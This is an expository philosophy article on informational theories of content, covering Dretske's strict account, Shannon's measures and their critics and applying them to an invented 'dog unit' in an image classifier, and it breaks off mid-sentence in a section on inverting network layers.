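# Informational theories of content and the activations of neural networks

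## Information, content and activations: the basic ideas

Informational theories of content are philosophical accounts of how a physical state can be about something. They share the idea that a state is about a thing because it carries information about that thing, roughly as the rings in a tree trunk carry information about the tree's age. Philosophers developed these theories for perception and belief in people and animals. The same question arises for artificial neural networks, whose internal states are long lists of numbers that researchers routinely describe as representing dogs, faces or parts of speech.

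A network that sorts photographs multiplies and adds numbers, and one of the numbers it computes goes up when the photograph shows a dog, though nothing in the number itself is obviously about dogs. In machine learning, this correlation is usually enough to call the number a representation. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren 2026) describes a representation in this engineering sense as an internal encoding of data that a model can use to perform some operation. Philosophers ask for more, including an account of when a representation is wrong. Suppose that a horse in poor lighting also makes the number go up. The number then correlates with dogs, with badly lit horses, and with the pattern of light that both produce on the camera. We need a reason to say that the network mistook the horse for a dog, rather than that it correctly represented "dog or badly lit horse". Jerry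 Fodor named this the disjunction problem. Landau and Keren argue that correlation alone cannot solve it, because the number correlates with all the candidates at once.

How serious the problem looks depends on what one means by "representation". In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) sort the notions of representation used in neuroscience, computer science and philosophy into three levels. On the loosest, any internal state that statistically depends on something represents it, provided the dependence is not spurious. The activity in a network's middle layers then represents the network's input, and a person's heart rate represents how excited the person is. Stricter notions also require the information to be relevant to the system's goals or in a form the system could use, or to actually affect what the system does. The loosest notion is easy to apply to data, but it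 does little to narrow down what a state represents. For example, certain cells in the visual cortex respond to a bright patch next to a dark one. They could represent an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects or a bit of texture, and on the loosest notion they represent all of these.

### Natural information and content

The English verb "mean" expresses two different relations, which Grice (1957) separated in *Meaning* with a simple test. It is contradictory to say that a patient's spots mean measles but that the patient does not have measles. However, someone can say without contradiction that three rings on the bell of a bus mean that the bus is full, then add that the conductor has made a mistake and the bus is half empty.

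Natural information is what one event or state indicates about another because the two are reliably connected, as the spots are with measles. It cannot be false, so if the patient turns out not to have measles, the spots never carried the information that he did, whatever the doctor concluded. Content is what a state represents, and it can be false, as in the bell example. A state misrepresents when its content is not true of the case at hand, so misrepresentation requires content.

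The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* describes a long dispute over whether false information is information at all. Several philosophers hold that meaningful, well-formed data count as information whether or not they are true. Someone who uses the word this way still needs to distinguish the spots from the bell in other terms.

Grice explained the bell's content by saying that somebody intends to produce a belief in an audience, and intends the audience's recognition of that intention to help produce it. This explanation doesn't work for the middle of a neural network, where nobody intends a particular number to communicate anything. It doesn't help much with brain cells either, since having intentions already involves having states with content. Natural information is an attractive starting point because it needs no one to intend or interpret it.

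In his 1981 book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, the American philosopher Fred Dretske tried to build content out of information. He wanted an ingredient that exists whether or not anyone appreciates it, and he found it in the lawful dependence of one event on another. The pointer of a fuel gauge, for example, depends on the fuel in the tank even when nobody looks. He called information in this sense "the raw material out of which minds were manufactured". Many cognitive scientists instead thought of information as something that minds impose on otherwise meaningless events. *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (Dretske, 1983) replied that this view assumes what needs explaining, which is why some physical systems can interpret events and others cannot. On Dretske's account, a signal carries the information that something is so only if the probability of its being so,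 given the signal, is 1. He explained error through learning. A child who learns to tell birds from other animals acquires an internal structure whose role is to carry the information that something is a bird. If an aeroplane later activates that structure and the child says "bird", the structure has failed in its role and the child has a false belief.

### Shannon's measures

Dretske borrowed his tools from communication engineering. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, asked how a message selected at one point could be reproduced at another, exactly or approximately. He set the meaning of messages aside as "irrelevant to the engineering problem". He focused on the set of possible messages from which the actual one is selected, because an engineer has to build a system that works for any of them.

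The simplest measure is surprisal, which is defined for a single outcome. An outcome with probability P has a surprisal of −log₂ P bits. A fair die has a 1/6 probability of showing a three, so that outcome has a surprisal of log₂ 6, or 2.58 bits (Dretske rounds this to 2.6). A certain outcome has a surprisal of zero, and each halving of the probability adds one bit. Because of the logarithm, the surprisals of independent outcomes add up, so threes on two fair dice have a combined surprisal of 5.17 bits.

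Entropy is the average surprisal of a source, with each outcome weighted by its probability:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

All six faces of the fair die have the same surprisal, so its entropy is also 2.58 bits. A loaded die that shows a six half the time and each other face one time in ten has an entropy of 2.16 bits. Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain, and for a given number of outcomes it is highest when they are all equally likely.

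Mutual information connects two variables. It is the average reduction in uncertainty about one of them from learning the other:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

The last term is the conditional entropy, the average uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. Suppose someone looks at the die and calls out only "odd" or "even". Three faces remain possible, which leaves log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, of uncertainty, so the call carries exactly 1 bit about the die. Shannon showed that learning one variable never increases the average uncertainty about another, so mutual information is never negative. The average uncertainty stays the same only if the two variables are independent.

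Pointwise mutual information concerns one particular outcome and one particular signal. It is the logarithm of how many times more probable the signal makes the outcome:

pmi(x;y) = log₂ [P(x|y) / P(x)]

The call "odd" doubles the probability of a three, from 1/6 to 1/3, so the value is 1 bit. Unlike the average, the pointwise value can be negative, because a signal can make an outcome less likely. Church and Hanks (1990), in *Word Association Norms, Mutual Information, and Lexicography*, used it to score how strongly pairs of words are associated in text, and credited the formula to Robert Fano's work of 1961. Fano called it "mutual information", which now usually means the average of the pointwise values over all pairs of outcome and signal, weighted by how often each pair occurs.

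None of these averages identifies the fact that a signal conveys. If the person watching the die calls out "low" for one to three and "high" for four to six, the call carries exactly 1 bit, just as "odd" or "even" did, but the listener learns something different. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a "yes" carries as much information in answer to a question about a flat car battery as in answer to a marriage proposal, provided that "yes" and "no" were equally likely both times. *Brief Excerpts from Warren Weaver's Introduction* states that even a message heavy with meaning and one that is pure nonsense can be exactly equal in information.

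Dretske pointed out that amounts of information can be averaged but contents cannot. There is no average of the news that his grandmother had a stroke and the news that his daughter is getting married. The formulas support his point, because they contain only probabilities. If the caller swaps the two words and says "odd" for every even number, the mutual information is still 1 bit, although anyone who takes the words in their usual sense will now be wrong every time. Baker and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a person wears prism glasses that flip the image entering the eyes. The wearer reaches left for things on the right, and it is natural to say that the visual system misrepresents where they are. But the wearer's visual states depend on the scene as strongly as anyone else's, so a measure of dependence gives no grounds for calling this an error.

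Still, calculating the averages requires the probability of each condition given each signal, and those probabilities do concern definite facts, such as the die showing a three given the call "odd". Dretske built his account on these probabilities and left the averages to engineers. Pointwise mutual information is closer to his concerns than the average is, because it is defined for a particular outcome and a particular signal. But whoever does the calculation chooses the outcome. The call "odd" has a pointwise value for "three", for "three or five", and for every other set of faces.

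### Activations and the dog unit

An activation is the number that one unit of a network outputs for a given input, and the activations of a layer form a vector. A feature is a property of the input, such as being about dogs, that researchers think a network encodes, often as a direction in the space of those vectors. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property of the input from the activations. Superposition is the hypothesis that a layer encodes more features than it has dimensions, using directions that are not all orthogonal.

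The meanings of these terms are not fully settled. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use "feature" for the direction or other geometric structure itself, and require that changing it should change the network's behaviour. The term is also vague about content. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) takes up the philosopher David Chalmers's point that general talk of features hides the variety of things a network might represent, which could be objects, properties or relations. Researchers in this field also routinely use Shannon's measures. They estimate the mutual information between a representation and a concept or label to judge how strongly the representation encodes it, though Barez and colleagues add that such an estimate does not by itself establish a causal mechanism.

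In an invented example, a network processes 1,000 images, of which 200 show dogs, 50 show wolves and 750 show other things. One of its units counts as firing when its activation exceeds a fixed threshold. It fires on 190 of the dog images, 10 of the wolf images and none of the others.

| | Dog | Wolf | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit fires | 190 | 10 | 0 | 200 |
| Unit silent | 10 | 40 | 750 | 800 |
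| Total | 200 | 50 | 750 | 1,000 |

The probability that a randomly chosen image shows a dog is 200/1,000, or 0.20. Given that the unit fires, it is 190/200, or 0.95. Firing therefore makes a dog 4.75 times as probable, and the pointwise mutual information between firing and "dog" is log₂ 4.75, about 2.25 bits. The surprisal of "dog", which is the information gained by learning that the image shows one, falls from 2.32 bits to 0.07 bits when the unit fires.

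The mutual information takes the silent cases into account as well. Uncertainty about whether an image shows a dog starts at 0.72 bits. It drops to 0.29 bits when the unit fires, which happens for a fifth of the images, and to 0.10 bits when the unit stays silent, since only 10 of the 800 images concerned show dogs. The average remaining uncertainty is about 0.13 bits, and the unit's activity carries the difference, about 0.59 bits. Averaging the pointwise values gives the same figure:

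| Case | Share of images | Pointwise mutual information (bits) | Contribution to the average (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fires, dog | 0.19 | 2.25 | 0.43 |
| Fires, not a dog | 0.01 | −4.00 | −0.04 |
| Silent, dog | 0.01 | −4.00 | −0.04 |
| Silent, not a dog | 0.79 | 0.30 | 0.24 |

The 0.59 bits measure how much information the unit carries about whether the image shows a dog. The same unit carries roughly 0.63 bits about which of the three kinds of image it is. A second unit that fired exactly when the first did not would carry the same amount of information about each.

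Wolves make up 5% of all the images and 5% of the images on which the unit fires. Firing therefore leaves the probability of a wolf unchanged, and the pointwise mutual information between firing and "wolf" is zero. The description "dog or wolf" fits 250 of the 1,000 images and all 200 on which the unit fires. Firing raises its probability from 0.25 to 1, so the pointwise mutual information is 2 bits, slightly less than for "dog" alone.

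## Dretske's strict account: information requires a conditional probability of one

When the dog unit fires, the probability that the image shows a dog or a wolf is 1, while the probability that it shows a dog is 0.95. For most purposes in machine learning the difference is small. In Dretske's theory it settles which piece of information the firing carries. His definition has two conditions, which Jäger (2004), in *Skepticism, Information, and Closure*, writes in the notation of probability theory. A signal r carries the information that s is F if and only if

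P(s is F | r and k) = 1, and

P(s is F | k) < 1.

Here r is a particular event or state, such as the position of a fuel gauge's pointer this morning. The letter s stands for an object, F for a property it may have, and k for what the receiver already knows about the possibilities at the source. The pointer carries the information that there is fuel in the tank only if the probability of an empty tank is zero given the pointer's position.

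### What the definition requires

Dretske includes the term k because the information a receiver gets from a signal depends on what the receiver already knows. Adams, in *The Informational Turn in Philosophy* (2003), gives the example of someone who knows that Dick Cheney comes from either Texas or Wyoming. When this person hears that Cheney is not from Texas, they receive the information that he is from Wyoming. A listener without that prior knowledge receives only the information that he is not from Texas.

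The second condition excludes anything the receiver already knew. In Jäger's example, you watch Jenny walk up to the front door, and then she gives her usual pattern of knocks. The knocks carry the information that Jenny has arrived to someone who did not see her, but not to you. Jäger admits that this may sound odd, since the knocks alone would have been enough for you to learn that she was there. The condition also means that no signal carries the information that 7 is prime, because the probability of that was already 1.

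Information in this sense is factive, meaning that it cannot be false, just as spots cannot mean measles in Grice's sense unless the patient has measles. Dretske thought that false information is no more a kind of information than a decoy duck is a kind of duck. A probability of 1 guarantees truth if there are finitely many possible cases and each has a nonzero probability. With continuous quantities it does not quite do so. For example, a dart that lands at random on a board has probability 1 of missing any given point, but it still hits some point.

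Dretske's demand for a lawful link closes this gap. Andrea Scarantino, in *Information as a Probabilistic Difference Maker* (2015), quotes a later passage of the 1981 book in which Dretske explains that he takes a conditional probability of 1 to mean that a regularity of nature prevents the signal from occurring when s is not F.

The lawful link also distinguishes information from coincidence. Suppose the thermometer in Dretske's room reads 72°F, and a room in another house happens to be 72°F too. The thermometer carries information only about his room, because it would not have read 72°F if his room had been colder, whereas the other room's temperature has no effect on the reading.

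This test makes information quite selective. Imagine a place where all the spheres happen to be plastic, by sheer accident. A brain state that depends on a thing's being spherical will then occur only in the presence of plastic things. It still need not carry the information that the thing is plastic, because no law connects the shape with the material. Dretske saw in this the beginnings of a feature of thought, since a person can also believe that something is a sphere without believing that it is plastic. (Where a law does connect two properties, information about one brings information about the other with it, and Dretske calls the second piece "nested" in the first.)

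If Dretske's probabilities were just frequencies in actual cases, the probability of plastic given the brain state would be 1, and the state would carry the information after all. But Dretske held that a purely accidental match does not change the conditional probability, however long the match lasts. His probabilities therefore have to reflect what could happen as well as what did happen.

### Three arguments for nothing less than 1

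A threshold of 0.9 or 0.99 would be much easier to meet. Dretske gave three reasons for refusing one.

Dretske's first argument concerns conjunctions. Suppose that a probability of 0.9 were enough, and that a signal gives "s is F" and "s is G" a probability of 0.91 each. If the two are never false together, at least one is false in 18% of cases, so "s is F and G" has a probability of only 0.82. The signal would then carry the information that s is F and the information that s is G, but not the information that s is both, which Dretske found unacceptable. Any higher threshold below 1 has the same problem. At 0.99, for example, two independent facts that just meet the threshold have a joint probability of about 0.98. A threshold of 1 avoids the problem, because two facts that each have a probability of 1 also have a joint probability of 1.

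The philosopher Patrick Suppes, in *Probability and information* (1983), a commentary on Dretske's book, did not regard this as an objection. He wrote that it is a standard fact about probability and matches how we reason, since we doubt a conclusion more when it rests on more separate pieces of evidence. Suppes is right about degrees of confidence. But the argument was aimed at anyone who holds that a signal either carries a piece of information or doesn't, and who only lowers the probability required for carrying it. They have to explain how a receiver could have two pieces of information but lack their conjunction. Suppes avoids this problem by letting information come in degrees, which is a larger change than lowering the required probability.

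The second argument relies on what Dretske calls the Xerox principle: if C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C carries the information that A. A perfect copy of a perfect copy, for example, should keep all the information in the original. Similarly, if the sound reaching your ears carries the information that the doorbell is ringing, and the ringing carries the information that someone is pressing the button, then the sound carries the information that someone is pressing the button. Dretske argued that without this principle, information could not flow along a chain of events.

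At probability 1 the principle takes one line to prove:

P(not A | C) ≤ P(not B | C) + P(B and not A | C) = 0 + 0 = 0

A can be false only if B is false or if B is true without A. The first term is zero because C carries the information that B. The second is zero because B never occurs without A, so it does not do so when C is present either. The other half of the definition also holds, since A must have been uncertain beforehand for B to carry information about it. (The proof assumes that k stays the same throughout.)

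The proof fails if the required probability is below 1. Consider a chain in which each link depends only on the one before it and gets the message right with probability 0.99. The probability that the message is still right is at least about 0.98 after two links, 0.90 after ten, and 0.37 after a hundred. With a threshold of 0.95, every link in the ten-link chain would carry the information about its predecessor, but the last link need not carry the information about the source. In Dretske's view, the information would then have failed to arrive even though no link had lost it.

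Suppes answered that this is a decay of information, which we should expect because real copying is subject to error. People who pass information along allow for such error, and he thought Dretske should do the same. Suppes's account is hard to dispute as a description of photocopies and rumours, and a theory has an advantage if it can express how much information a chain has lost.

However, the probability at the end of a chain can be zero even when every link is strong. A penguin is certainly a bird, and a bird picked at random very probably flies, but a penguin certainly does not. The calculation for the ten-link chain excluded such cases because it treated each link as depending only on the one before. A photocopier satisfies that assumption fairly well, because it copies the sheet on the glass without access to the original. Anyone who gives up the Xerox principle needs some such assumption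 to say when a chain is safe, whereas Dretske's version of the principle holds for every chain.

In the third argument, someone draws a ball at random from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones. Dretske thought that you clearly cannot know the ball is red just from the composition of the bag, although the probability is 0.94. He then asked why anyone should suppose that you have the information that it is red. Adding more red balls would not change this, so any threshold below 1 seems arbitrary.

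This argument depends on a tie between information and knowledge that Suppes did not accept. He pointed out that we routinely use the word "information" for partial, probabilistic news. In his example, his lawyer is on holiday and the office doesn't know exactly where, but it has information about the lawyer's travel plans, from which Suppes concludes that the lawyer is almost certainly somewhere on the East Coast.

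The office has the information *that* the lawyer was scheduled to fly into New York yesterday, which may well satisfy Dretske's definition. It also has information *about* his whereabouts, in the looser sense that his schedule makes some places more likely than others. Ordinary English allows both uses, so the example doesn't refute the strict account of "information that", but it does show that the account leaves out much of what people want from a theory of information.

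### Whether any real signal qualifies

The most common objection is that hardly anything meets this standard. Scarantino calls this the Stringency Problem. Ulrich Stegmann, in *Prospects for probabilistic theories of natural information*, lists critics who have raised it, from Suppes in 1983 to Scarantino and Gualtiero Piccinini in 2010. Stegmann describes the underlying intuition that we seem able to learn one thing from another even when the two occur together only 60% of the time.

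A review of Dretske's book gave the example of a Geiger counter whose click carries the information that something emitted an alpha ray. Suppes called the example artificial, because physicists who count particles always expect some false alarms and some misses. Only the false alarms matter for Dretske's condition, since if a counter missed half the particles but never clicked without one, the probability of a particle given a click would still be 1. But real counters do give false alarms, and Suppes thought it absurd to conclude that such experiments convey no information.

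Suppes had a stronger objection about measurements of continuous quantities. Dretske had written that nobody hesitates to say that a boiler attendant who consults the pressure gauge knows the pressure. Suppes replied that the attendant knows at most the reading. He argued that scientists since the eighteenth century have built an elaborate theory of error because they recognize that some random errors persist despite every effort to remove them.

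A defender of the strict account could make the information less precise. A gauge that reads 100 might carry the information that the pressure is between 95 and 105 units, rather than exactly 100. This works if the gauge's errors have a firm limit. But if the errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), as statisticians often assume, no finite range has a probability of exactly 1. Even a range of six standard deviations on either side of the reading leaves out about two cases in a billion, so on the strict account the gauge does not carry the information that the pressure is within that range.

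The philosopher Ruth Millikan argued in *What has Natural Information to do with Intentional Representation?* (2001) that most of what an animal needs to know about its surroundings is not available as information of Dretske's kind. She also observed that Dretske often seems to use a less strict notion than the one he defined. *Millikan's teleosemantic machinery* reports a stronger claim from her 2004 book, that if the probability had to be 1, no animal could ever learn about anything by perceiving signs of it.

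### Channel conditions and relevant alternatives

Dretske expected this complaint and devoted a chapter of the 1981 book to it. His reply begins with how engineers treat instruments such as voltmeters. The position of a voltmeter's pointer depends on the voltage, but also on the stiffness of a spring and the electrical resistance of the leads. If the spring weakened, the same position would correspond to a different voltage. To calculate how much information the meter transmits, engineers treat the spring and the leads as fixed and ask how the pointer varies with the voltage.

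Dretske calls these fixed circumstances channel conditions. The possibilities they exclude, such as a spring that suddenly behaves like putty or a prankster who interferes with the needle, are irrelevant alternatives, and their probability in the calculation is zero. He argued that the calculation must exclude them, because if every logical possibility counted, no instrument would transmit any information. Jäger quotes his concession that no signal can exclude everything that is "consistently imaginable". Dretske compared this to calling a refrigerator empty when it has no food in it, even though it contains air, because we don't count molecules as things for that purpose.

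Which alternatives are relevant can depend on the surroundings. Alvin Goldman's *Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge* (1976), which Dretske cites, contains a well-known example. A driver named Henry looks at a barn in clear view, and most of us would say that he knows it is a barn. Then we learn that the district is full of papier-mâché facades that look exactly like barns from the road. Nothing about the barn or Henry's eyesight has changed, but we are now reluctant to say that he knows, because the possibility that he is looking at a facade, which would normally be far-fetched, has become relevant.

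Dretske required a channel condition to be stable and permanent enough for us to take it for granted. He admitted that deciding what is stable enough has an "arbitrary or pragmatic element", but he thought this was no objection, because our ordinary concept of knowledge contains the same element.

The reply deals well with demons and putty springs but is less effective against the cases that worried Suppes. Scarantino makes the point with one of Dretske's own examples, a doorbell. Even if the condition of the wiring and the absence of a demon who presses buttons are channel conditions, children may still ring the bell and run away. If they account for one ring in fifty, the probability that a visitor is at the door, given that the bell has rung, is 0.98. An engineer can't ignore the children as an exotic possibility, because they actually turn up. The random errors in Suppes's gauge are similar.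 They vary from one reading to the next, so they can't belong to the stable background against which one measures variation.

Dretske could insist on stability and accept that the ring carries the information that someone pressed the button but not that a visitor is at the door. Likewise, the Geiger counter's click carries the information that either an alpha particle or some source of false alarms set it off. On this reading, plenty of real signals carry information, so the charge that almost nothing qualifies is too strong. But the information is often less specific than what the receiver needs. An animal that hears a rustle needs to know whether a predator is there, but on the strict account the rustle may carry only the information "predator or wind".

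The other option is to treat the children's absence as a channel condition anyway, since we do say that a doorbell tells us we have a visitor. But if we could treat any exception this way, every signal would carry whatever information we wanted it to carry. The stability requirement prevents this, so Dretske can't relax it very far.

### Background knowledge and laws

Another objection is that the theory seems to assume what it sets out to explain. Dretske wanted to explain knowledge in terms of information, but his definition of information includes k, what the receiver already knows. Scarantino describes this as a standard criticism.

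Dretske answered that one can remove k, the receiver's prior knowledge, by applying the definition again. Suppose your chess opponent has moved a knight, and you learn from a signal that it is not on a certain square. You already know that your opponent's other pieces occupy all but one of the other squares it could have reached, so the signal carries the information that the knight is on the remaining one. Your knowledge of those other pieces came from earlier signals, which carried their information relative to less prior knowledge. Dretske claimed that if we trace this back far enough, we reach signals whose information does not depend on any prior knowledge about the source.

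The strategy isn't circular if the tracing back ends. Scarantino comments that, to his knowledge, nobody has worked out the details. One difficulty is that the signals where the tracing ends must meet the requirement of probability 1 under channel conditions alone, without help from k. Answering the circularity objection therefore depends on answering the stringency objection. The chess example also relies on knowing how a knight moves, and it isn't obvious which earlier signal made that rule certain. The issue hardly arises for a fuel gauge or a unit in a network, because neither has any prior knowledge in the ordinary sense, so k can be empty unless we introduce a reader who knows something.

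Dretske's explanation of probability 1 in terms of laws is another way to avoid the problem, since it does not mention k. On this version, a signal carries the information that s is F if it is a law that the signal would not have occurred had s not been F. Scarantino notes that this makes the Stringency Problem considerably worse, because the correlation must now be perfect and also follow from a law of nature or logic. Philosophers usually take laws to hold very generally and to mention no particular individuals. *Some Thoughts on Millikan's Varieties of Meaning*, a set of lecture notes on Millikan's 2004 book, adds that there is clearly information about particular people, such as George Bush, but no laws about them.

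In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske no longer demanded laws. He required only "some condition, lawful or otherwise, that explains the persistence of the correlation". A doorbell meets this requirement. No law of nature connects bells with buttons, but the wiring explains why pressing the button continues to ring the bell. The coincidentally matching rooms still fail, because nothing keeps their temperatures the same.

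The change also allows correlations that hold only locally. In an example of Millikan's, quail leave tracks in one area, and pheasants leave tracks that look the same in a neighbouring area. No law ties tracks of that shape to quail, but there may still be a good explanation of why only quail make them in the first area, for instance that pheasants cannot live there. An animal that stays in that area can then rely on the tracks. On the 1988 version, the tracks can carry the information that quail have passed, as long as there are no exceptions inside the area.

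That last proviso shows that Dretske relaxed what must explain the correlation but still required the correlation to be perfect. Scarantino regards the change as an improvement that does not go far enough, since most of the correlations that animals and people rely on have exceptions. If a few pheasants stray across the boundary each year, the tracks no longer carry the information that quail have passed, however well we can explain why pheasants are rare.

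### The verdict on the dog unit

We can apply the definition to the unit that fires on 190 images of dogs and 10 of wolves. For now, we will treat the 1,000 images as all the cases there are and let k be empty.

| The image shows | Probability beforehand | Probability given firing | Does firing carry this information? |
|---|---|---|---|
| a dog | 0.20 | 0.95 | No |
| a wolf | 0.05 | 0.05 | No |
| a dog or a wolf | 0.25 | 1 | Yes |
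| a dog, a wolf or something else | 1 | 1 | No, because it was already certain |

On Dretske's strict account, the unit's silence carries no information about which kind of image the network is shown. The 800 images on which the unit stays silent include dogs, wolves and other things, so silence does not exclude any of them. Silence does make a dog much less likely, but that is not enough on the strict account, although silence contributed to the unit's 0.59 bits of mutual information.

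Background knowledge can change the result. Suppose someone reads the unit's activation and already knows from a caption that the image does not show a wolf. For this reader, firing raises the probability of a dog from 200/950, or about 0.21, to 1, so it carries the information that the image shows a dog. The same would hold if the network worked only with pictures from a city kennel that never houses wolves. The absence of wolves would then be a reasonable channel condition, like the absence of pheasants from the quail's area. It would not be reasonable for the set of 1,000 images, because one in twenty shows a wolf and some of those images make the unit fire.

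Firing carries the information "dog or wolf" only relative to a choice of cases, and we simply stipulated the set of 1,000 images. If we add a single badly lit horse on which the unit fires, the probability of "dog or wolf" given firing falls to 200/201, and firing no longer carries that information. The pointwise mutual information barely changes, from 2 bits to 1.99. If the original set lacked such a horse only by accident, then the link between firing and "dog or wolf" resembles the link between the spheres and plastic, and by Dretske's own standards the unit never carried the information.

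Dretske's theory correctly implies that the firing guarantees "dog or wolf" and does not carry the information "dog". Someone who sees only that the unit has fired is in almost the same position as someone with Dretske's bag, except that 95 in every hundred balls are now red. If you can't know that the ball is red, you can't know from the firing alone that the image shows a dog. This answer also preserves the difference between natural information and content. Ten of the images show no dog, so the firing on those ten can't have carried the information that there was one.

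The verdict is harder to accept if information has to supply the unit's content. Dretske explained error as a structure's failure to perform the role that learning gave it. If the unit fired at some wolves throughout its training, it never carried the information "dog", and it is unclear how training could have given it the role of carrying that information. If its role is instead to carry "dog or wolf", then firing at a wolf is not a mistake. Millikan defended a less strict notion of information partly to avoid this result, because she held that a creature can represent one kind of thing without being able to tell it apart from another. A defender of Dretske could answer that the training was aimed at dogs, because people had labelled the dog images as dogs. But then the unit's content would come from the labels rather than from the information it carried.

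## Nested information, digital form and the most specific content of a signal

Whenever the dog unit fires, the image shows a dog or a wolf, so it also shows a mammal and does not show a bus. If some of the other images show buses, the strict account counts both of these facts as further information that the firing carries. More generally, the firing carries the information that the image belongs to every group that includes the 200 images on which the unit fires and leaves out at least one of the other 800, and there are more than 10²⁴⁰ such groups.

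Dretske accepted that a signal has no single informational content, and thought information differs from meaning in this respect. If Herman says he won't come to a party, his statement means just that. It may also carry the information that he dislikes the host and can speak English, but it means neither. Anyone who wants to build content out of information therefore needs a rule for choosing which piece of information is the content.

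### Analytic and nomic nesting

Analytic nesting follows from logic or from the meanings of words. A signal that carries the information that a figure is a square also carries the information that it is a rectangle, and no change in the world could make it carry the first without the second. Nomic nesting (from the Greek *nomos*, "law") depends on how the world works. The sound of a doorbell carries the information that someone is pressing the button only because of how the bell is wired. If an electrician adds a motion sensor that can also ring the bell, the sound still carries the information that the bell is ringing, but it no longer carries the information that someone is pressing the button.

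Because nomic nesting runs back along causal chains, it is hard to say which stage of the chain a state is about. When someone sees a dog, the resulting brain state depends on both the dog and the pattern of light on the retina. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* lists this among the standard problems for causal theories, which have to explain why the state is about the dog and not about the retinal pattern or some other stage in between. The same problem arises for an image network, with pixel values in place of the retinal pattern.

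### Digital and analog form

Dretske's rule for choosing one piece of information relies on a distinction from *Sensation and Perception* (1981), a chapter of his book. A signal carries the information that s is F in digital form if and only if it carries no information about s beyond what is nested in s's being F. If the signal also carries more specific information about s, it carries the information that s is F in analog form. Dretske acknowledged that this differs from the usual distinction between discrete and continuous quantities.

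Suppose there is a red apple in a white bowl. The sentence "That is an apple" carries in digital form the information that the thing is an apple, because a listener learns nothing more specific about it. A photograph carries the same information in analog form, since it also shows roughly what colour and size the apple is and what lies next to it. The photograph carries in digital form the most specific information it contains about the apple, but putting that into words would take an enormously long sentence.

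Dretske also described a speedometer connected to a device that tells learner drivers when to change gear. The pointer can show any of 100 speeds. If these are equally likely, its position carries about 6.64 bits. The device has four tones, and the third sounds between 25 and 49 mph. At 43 mph, both the pointer and the tone carry the information that the speed is in this range. The pointer carries it in analog form because it also shows the exact speed, while the tone, with only 2 bits, carries it in digital form.

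Dretske held that recognition consists in this loss of information. To recognise something, a system must treat different things as the same, which it can't do without discarding information. He imagined a buzzer that sounds only when a scene exactly matches a certain photograph. The buzzer carries all the information in the photograph, but it recognises nothing because it has only changed the physical form of that information. Similarly, a computer that passed on everything it received about a handwritten A would be "merely a sophisticated transducer".

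### The most specific content

Dretske identified the content of a belief with the information that an internal structure carries in digital form. If we picture nested information as a set of shells, this is the outermost one. In *Covariance II* and the next chapter, on Dretske, the philosopher Robert Cummins describes the rule as picking the informational content that is nested in no other.

When the possibilities are finite, the requirement of probability 1 ensures that there is a most specific piece of information that a signal carries. Under this requirement, a signal that carries two pieces of information also carries their conjunction, so the most specific piece is the conjunction of all the information it carries.

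The rule also handles some difficult cases, such as a child learning the word "water". Every sample of water the child learns from carries the information that it contains oxygen atoms. Dretske pointed out that rust and air also contain oxygen, but the child does not call them water. The structure in the child's head therefore responds to something more specific than the presence of oxygen.

If a system's state depends only on its input, the outermost information in the state is that the input was one of those that produce it. For the dog unit, the outermost information is that the image is one of the 200 on which the unit fires. "Dog or wolf" is less specific, because the unit does not fire on 10 of the dogs and 40 of the wolves. The firing therefore carries the information "dog or wolf" only in analog form, so by Dretske's rule this is not its content.

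### The learning period

If content were just the outermost information, no belief could be false, because information cannot be false. Dretske therefore held that learning fixes the content of a type of structure, and that later instances keep this content even when they fail to carry the information. He compared this to a map, on which blue ink means water because its function is to carry that information, so a blue patch still means water where the mapmaker has made a mistake.

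This requires a learning period in which the connection is perfect, followed by a period in which it need not be. Cummins objects that there seems to be no non-circular way to say when the first period ends. People learn to identify things without ever becoming perfect at it. We could stipulate that learning ends only when performance is perfect, but then there may be no learning periods at all. He adds that the account leaves out any innate representations.

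Cummins also asks what would have happened if an aeroplane had flown over during the lessons. The child who later calls an aeroplane a "bird" would presumably have done so then. Dretske's probabilities cover such possible cases, so it is unclear how the structure ever carried the information that something was a bird. Dretske could treat the absence of aeroplanes as a channel condition of the lessons, but not if they were absent merely by luck.

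Dretske turned to functions in a 1986 article and developed the idea in *Explaining Behavior* (1988). On this view, a state means whatever it has the function of indicating. Things can fail to perform their functions, so explaining error no longer requires a perfect connection that held until some date and then lapsed. If someone fills a fuel tank with water, the gauge still has the function of indicating fuel, so it misrepresents the tank as full of fuel. Learning still matters in the 1988 book, because it can give an internal state a function by connecting it to behaviour because of what it indicates.

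Functions can be unclear too. Some marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that align them with the earth's magnetic field, and in the northern hemisphere this leads them down, away from the oxygen that would kill them. If we move a southern bacterium north, it swims up and dies. Its magnet has misrepresented the direction of safe water if its function was to indicate that direction, but has misrepresented nothing if its function was only to indicate the magnetic field.

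Dretske thought a more complex organism could settle the matter. If a single internal state responds to either the magnet or a temperature sensor, it does not reliably indicate what either sensor is doing, but it may still indicate where the safe water is. Cummins replies that this argument still depends on what the state would indicate under optimal conditions, which reintroduces the perfect connection that was supposed to hold during learning.

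### How much deep layers discard

If Dretske is right about recognition, a network that classifies photographs should lose information from layer to layer. Given a photograph of an apple in a bowl, the first layer may carry information about the apple's colour and its position in the bowl, but the last layer should carry only something like "apple".

Researchers can test this by inversion, reconstructing an input from the activations it produced. In *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015) inverted AlexNet, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes using five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. For each layer, they trained a second network to predict the photograph from that layer's activations, minimizing squared error. The best such prediction is the average of all natural images that could have produced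 those activations, so the result is blurred wherever these images differ.

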